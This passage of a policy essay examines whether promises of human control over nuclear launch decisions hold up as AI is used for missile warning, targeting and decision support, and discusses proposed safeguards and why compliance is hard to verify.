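| Who judges that the conditions hold? | People must take part in every critical step | Not specified | Not covered | People must oversee the system, but not necessarily judge each warning |
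| Who can still stop a launch? | The people in the loop, by not acting | Not specified | Whoever must act to carry out the order | Human overseers, if they have time |

A government could keep a promise that humans will decide whether to launch and still let software shape most of that decision. Suppose a warning program alerts the president whenever it calculates at least a 90% chance that an attack is real. If engineers lower the threshold to 70%, the president will face more false alarms and probably miss fewer real attacks. The change would not break the US–China statement, because the president still makes every launch decision.

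The four texts also don't specify what the president must be shown. From the same data, a screen might show "attack confirmed, high confidence", or it might show that a satellite has detected missiles but one of two radars has not. The second display gives the president a reason to wait. The texts don't specify how long the president must have to decide either, so thirty seconds would satisfy their wording, though not their purpose.

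The hardest question is whether activating a system counts as the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lowther and McGiffin could argue that the automatic mode of their proposed American dead hand meets the US–China wording, because the president would have chosen the responses in advance. That mode would be much harder to reconcile with the 2022 promise, since software would assess the attack and send the order with no human in the loop. Section 1638 also seems to require somebody to act after the president decides, although a lawyer might argue that switching on the automatic mode meets that requirement.

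American courts have also not settled whether putting a launch-on-warning system into operation is itself a decision to fight a nuclear war. The appeal court that heard Clifford Johnson's challenge to launch on warning in 1985 did not rule on the question.

A launch machine does not need AI. Engineers in the 1960s could have built a circuit that fires missiles when three sensors register an explosion, and a rule that covers only AI might not apply to it. The Senate committee's draft partly avoids this problem by also covering autonomy.

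### What armed forces are automating

Most public information about AI in nuclear command comes from general statements by officials. In October 2024 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". His successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, quoted both in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Neither statement shows which tools the command uses during a missile warning.

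In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) sort existing and possible nuclear uses of AI into three areas. In strategic warning, AI searches satellite, radar and intelligence data for signs of an attack. In targeting, it helps to find and track targets and guide weapons to them. In decision support, it collects, analyses and passes on information, and may recommend what to do.

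Governments also define nuclear command differently. Su and colleagues report that American officials use the term for the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces, while in China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems. A Chinese promise to keep people in control of "nuclear command" might therefore leave out satellites and analysts that an American promise would cover.

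Su and colleagues describe how worry about missing an attack could encourage states to automate more, particularly if they fear stealthy or very fast weapons. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar they cite, raises the opposite concern, that officials who can't see how an AI system reached its conclusion may doubt it in an emergency, when they have the least time to check.

### Whether these tools strengthen human control

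Supporters regard these uses as ordinary automation that could leave people better informed and give them more time. If software saved two minutes in assessing a warning and two more in preparing the launch order, the president would have eleven minutes instead of the seven in Blair's timetable. Software can also detect a hacker or a corrupted message, as the checks added after the 1980 chip failure did. Better cybersecurity makes it more likely that the president sees real data and that crews receive a real order, and none of these improvements requires giving a machine launch authority.

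Critics doubt that faster software will give leaders more time to decide. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, told a forum in November 2026 that fast AI processing could shorten deliberation and leave fewer chances to calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). He also accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately. Kimball warned that speed could weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. Su and colleagues add that a state afraid of falling behind an enemy's AI might adopt launch on warning, which would leave its leaders with less time however good their software was.

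Leaders could also approve a choice that software has already narrowed. Suppose planners have prepared 20 strike options. During an attack, a program rejects 17, ranks the other three and marks one as recommended. The president still chooses, but from a list that nobody has had time to check. American presidents already choose from options that others prepared, so a short list does not by itself take away their control. But planners and lawyers review those options in peacetime, whereas software could produce its ranking during a crisis. Automation bias might then make the president less likely to ask what the program had left out.

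The two arguments mostly concern different tools. Software that combines sensor data into a single probability, or recommends a response, can greatly influence whether a leader believes an attack is real, while software that protects a communications link or checks a launch message has little influence on that belief. Extra minutes are also more likely to prevent a mistaken launch if leaders have practised rejecting false warnings and can still see where sensors disagree.

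### Making the promise checkable

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements need to turn the general principle of human control into operational safeguards. The first step would be to define what a human must do before a launch. Governments could agree, for example, that no nuclear weapon will be launched unless at least two people act after the warning or attack that prompts the launch. Activating a system earlier would then not count as the decision to launch, but a commander could still retaliate under advance orders.

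The two people would also need evidence that did not all come from the same program. Warning centres could keep one source of data that AI does not process and show it separately. A rule like the one Strategic Air Command adopted after the 1980 chip failure could require officers to check the program's output against this source before telling a leader they were highly confident an attack was under way. This check would help only if the officers had enough time and training to understand the raw data.

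A minimum decision time would directly protect deliberation, but it would also restrict military options. Missiles from Russia take about half an hour to reach the United States, so a one-hour minimum would prevent the president from launching on warning. A ten-minute minimum might leave enough time to launch on warning of missiles from Russia, but often not of missiles from a submarine close to the coast. The president would then have to wait until after the submarine attack to respond, or break the rule. States whose forces can survive an attack could accept a longer minimum more easily than states that fear losing their missiles in a first strike.

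Governments can also look for weaknesses in their own systems. In the early 1990s a commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed the safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons. In 2021 Congress required a new independent review of nuclear weapons, command and warning systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has urged other nuclear-armed states to conduct their own "fail-safe" reviews. Such reviews don't require enemy inspectors, and a government can fix the faults it finds without disclosing them, but outsiders have to trust that the review was thorough.

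A risk assessment would examine each new tool before it was deployed and officers came to depend on it. The assessors could ask how the tool might cause a false alarm or hide a real attack, what happens if an enemy feeds it false data, and whether people can still do the job if it fails. The Senate committee's draft includes comparable rules for military AI and autonomous weapons in general. They would require ways for people to intervene, tests against enemies who adapt, records of how systems choose targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check how these systems perform, although the year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

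Governments could also set a limit on the chance of a mistaken launch and require designers to show that a system stays below it. Nuclear crises are too rare for designers to prove this from experience, so they would have to rely on models and tests. If they wrote down their assumptions, reviewers could at least challenge them.

### Why verification is hard

Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count missiles, but neither can easily establish whether a launch computer needs a person's approval before launching. Even an honest demonstration would show only how the system worked that day, because the government could install different software the next. Systems that need approval and systems that don't might also use identical equipment, with a single setting determining whether the software advises an officer or sends the launch order itself.

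A thorough inspection would endanger the state that allowed it, because knowing how an order reaches the missiles would help an enemy block the order. Governments that distrust each other have also lost ways to check much simpler things. Kimball notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in 2026.

Partial checks are more realistic. Officers from two countries could describe to each other the human steps in a launch, or watch an exercise in which crews must turn physical keys. Su and colleagues suggest that states begin by identifying which features of AI systems they find most destabilising. Two governments might agree, for instance, not to connect warning software directly to launch equipment. They could not fully verify this, but officials who broke the agreement would have to hide the connection from more of their own colleagues, and a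 defector or leaked document might expose them.

Some governments may prefer to leave their arrangements unclear, because doubt about whether a machine would respond could discourage a decapitation strike even if no such machine exists.

A government can promise human control without telling an enemy which people hold launch authority. Britain's letters of last resort, for example, leave an attacker unsure how British submarine commanders would respond. Other governments could give launch authority in advance to several hidden commanders and promise never to give it to a machine. One of those commanders could still make a mistake, and the promise would reassure a rival only if the rival believed it.
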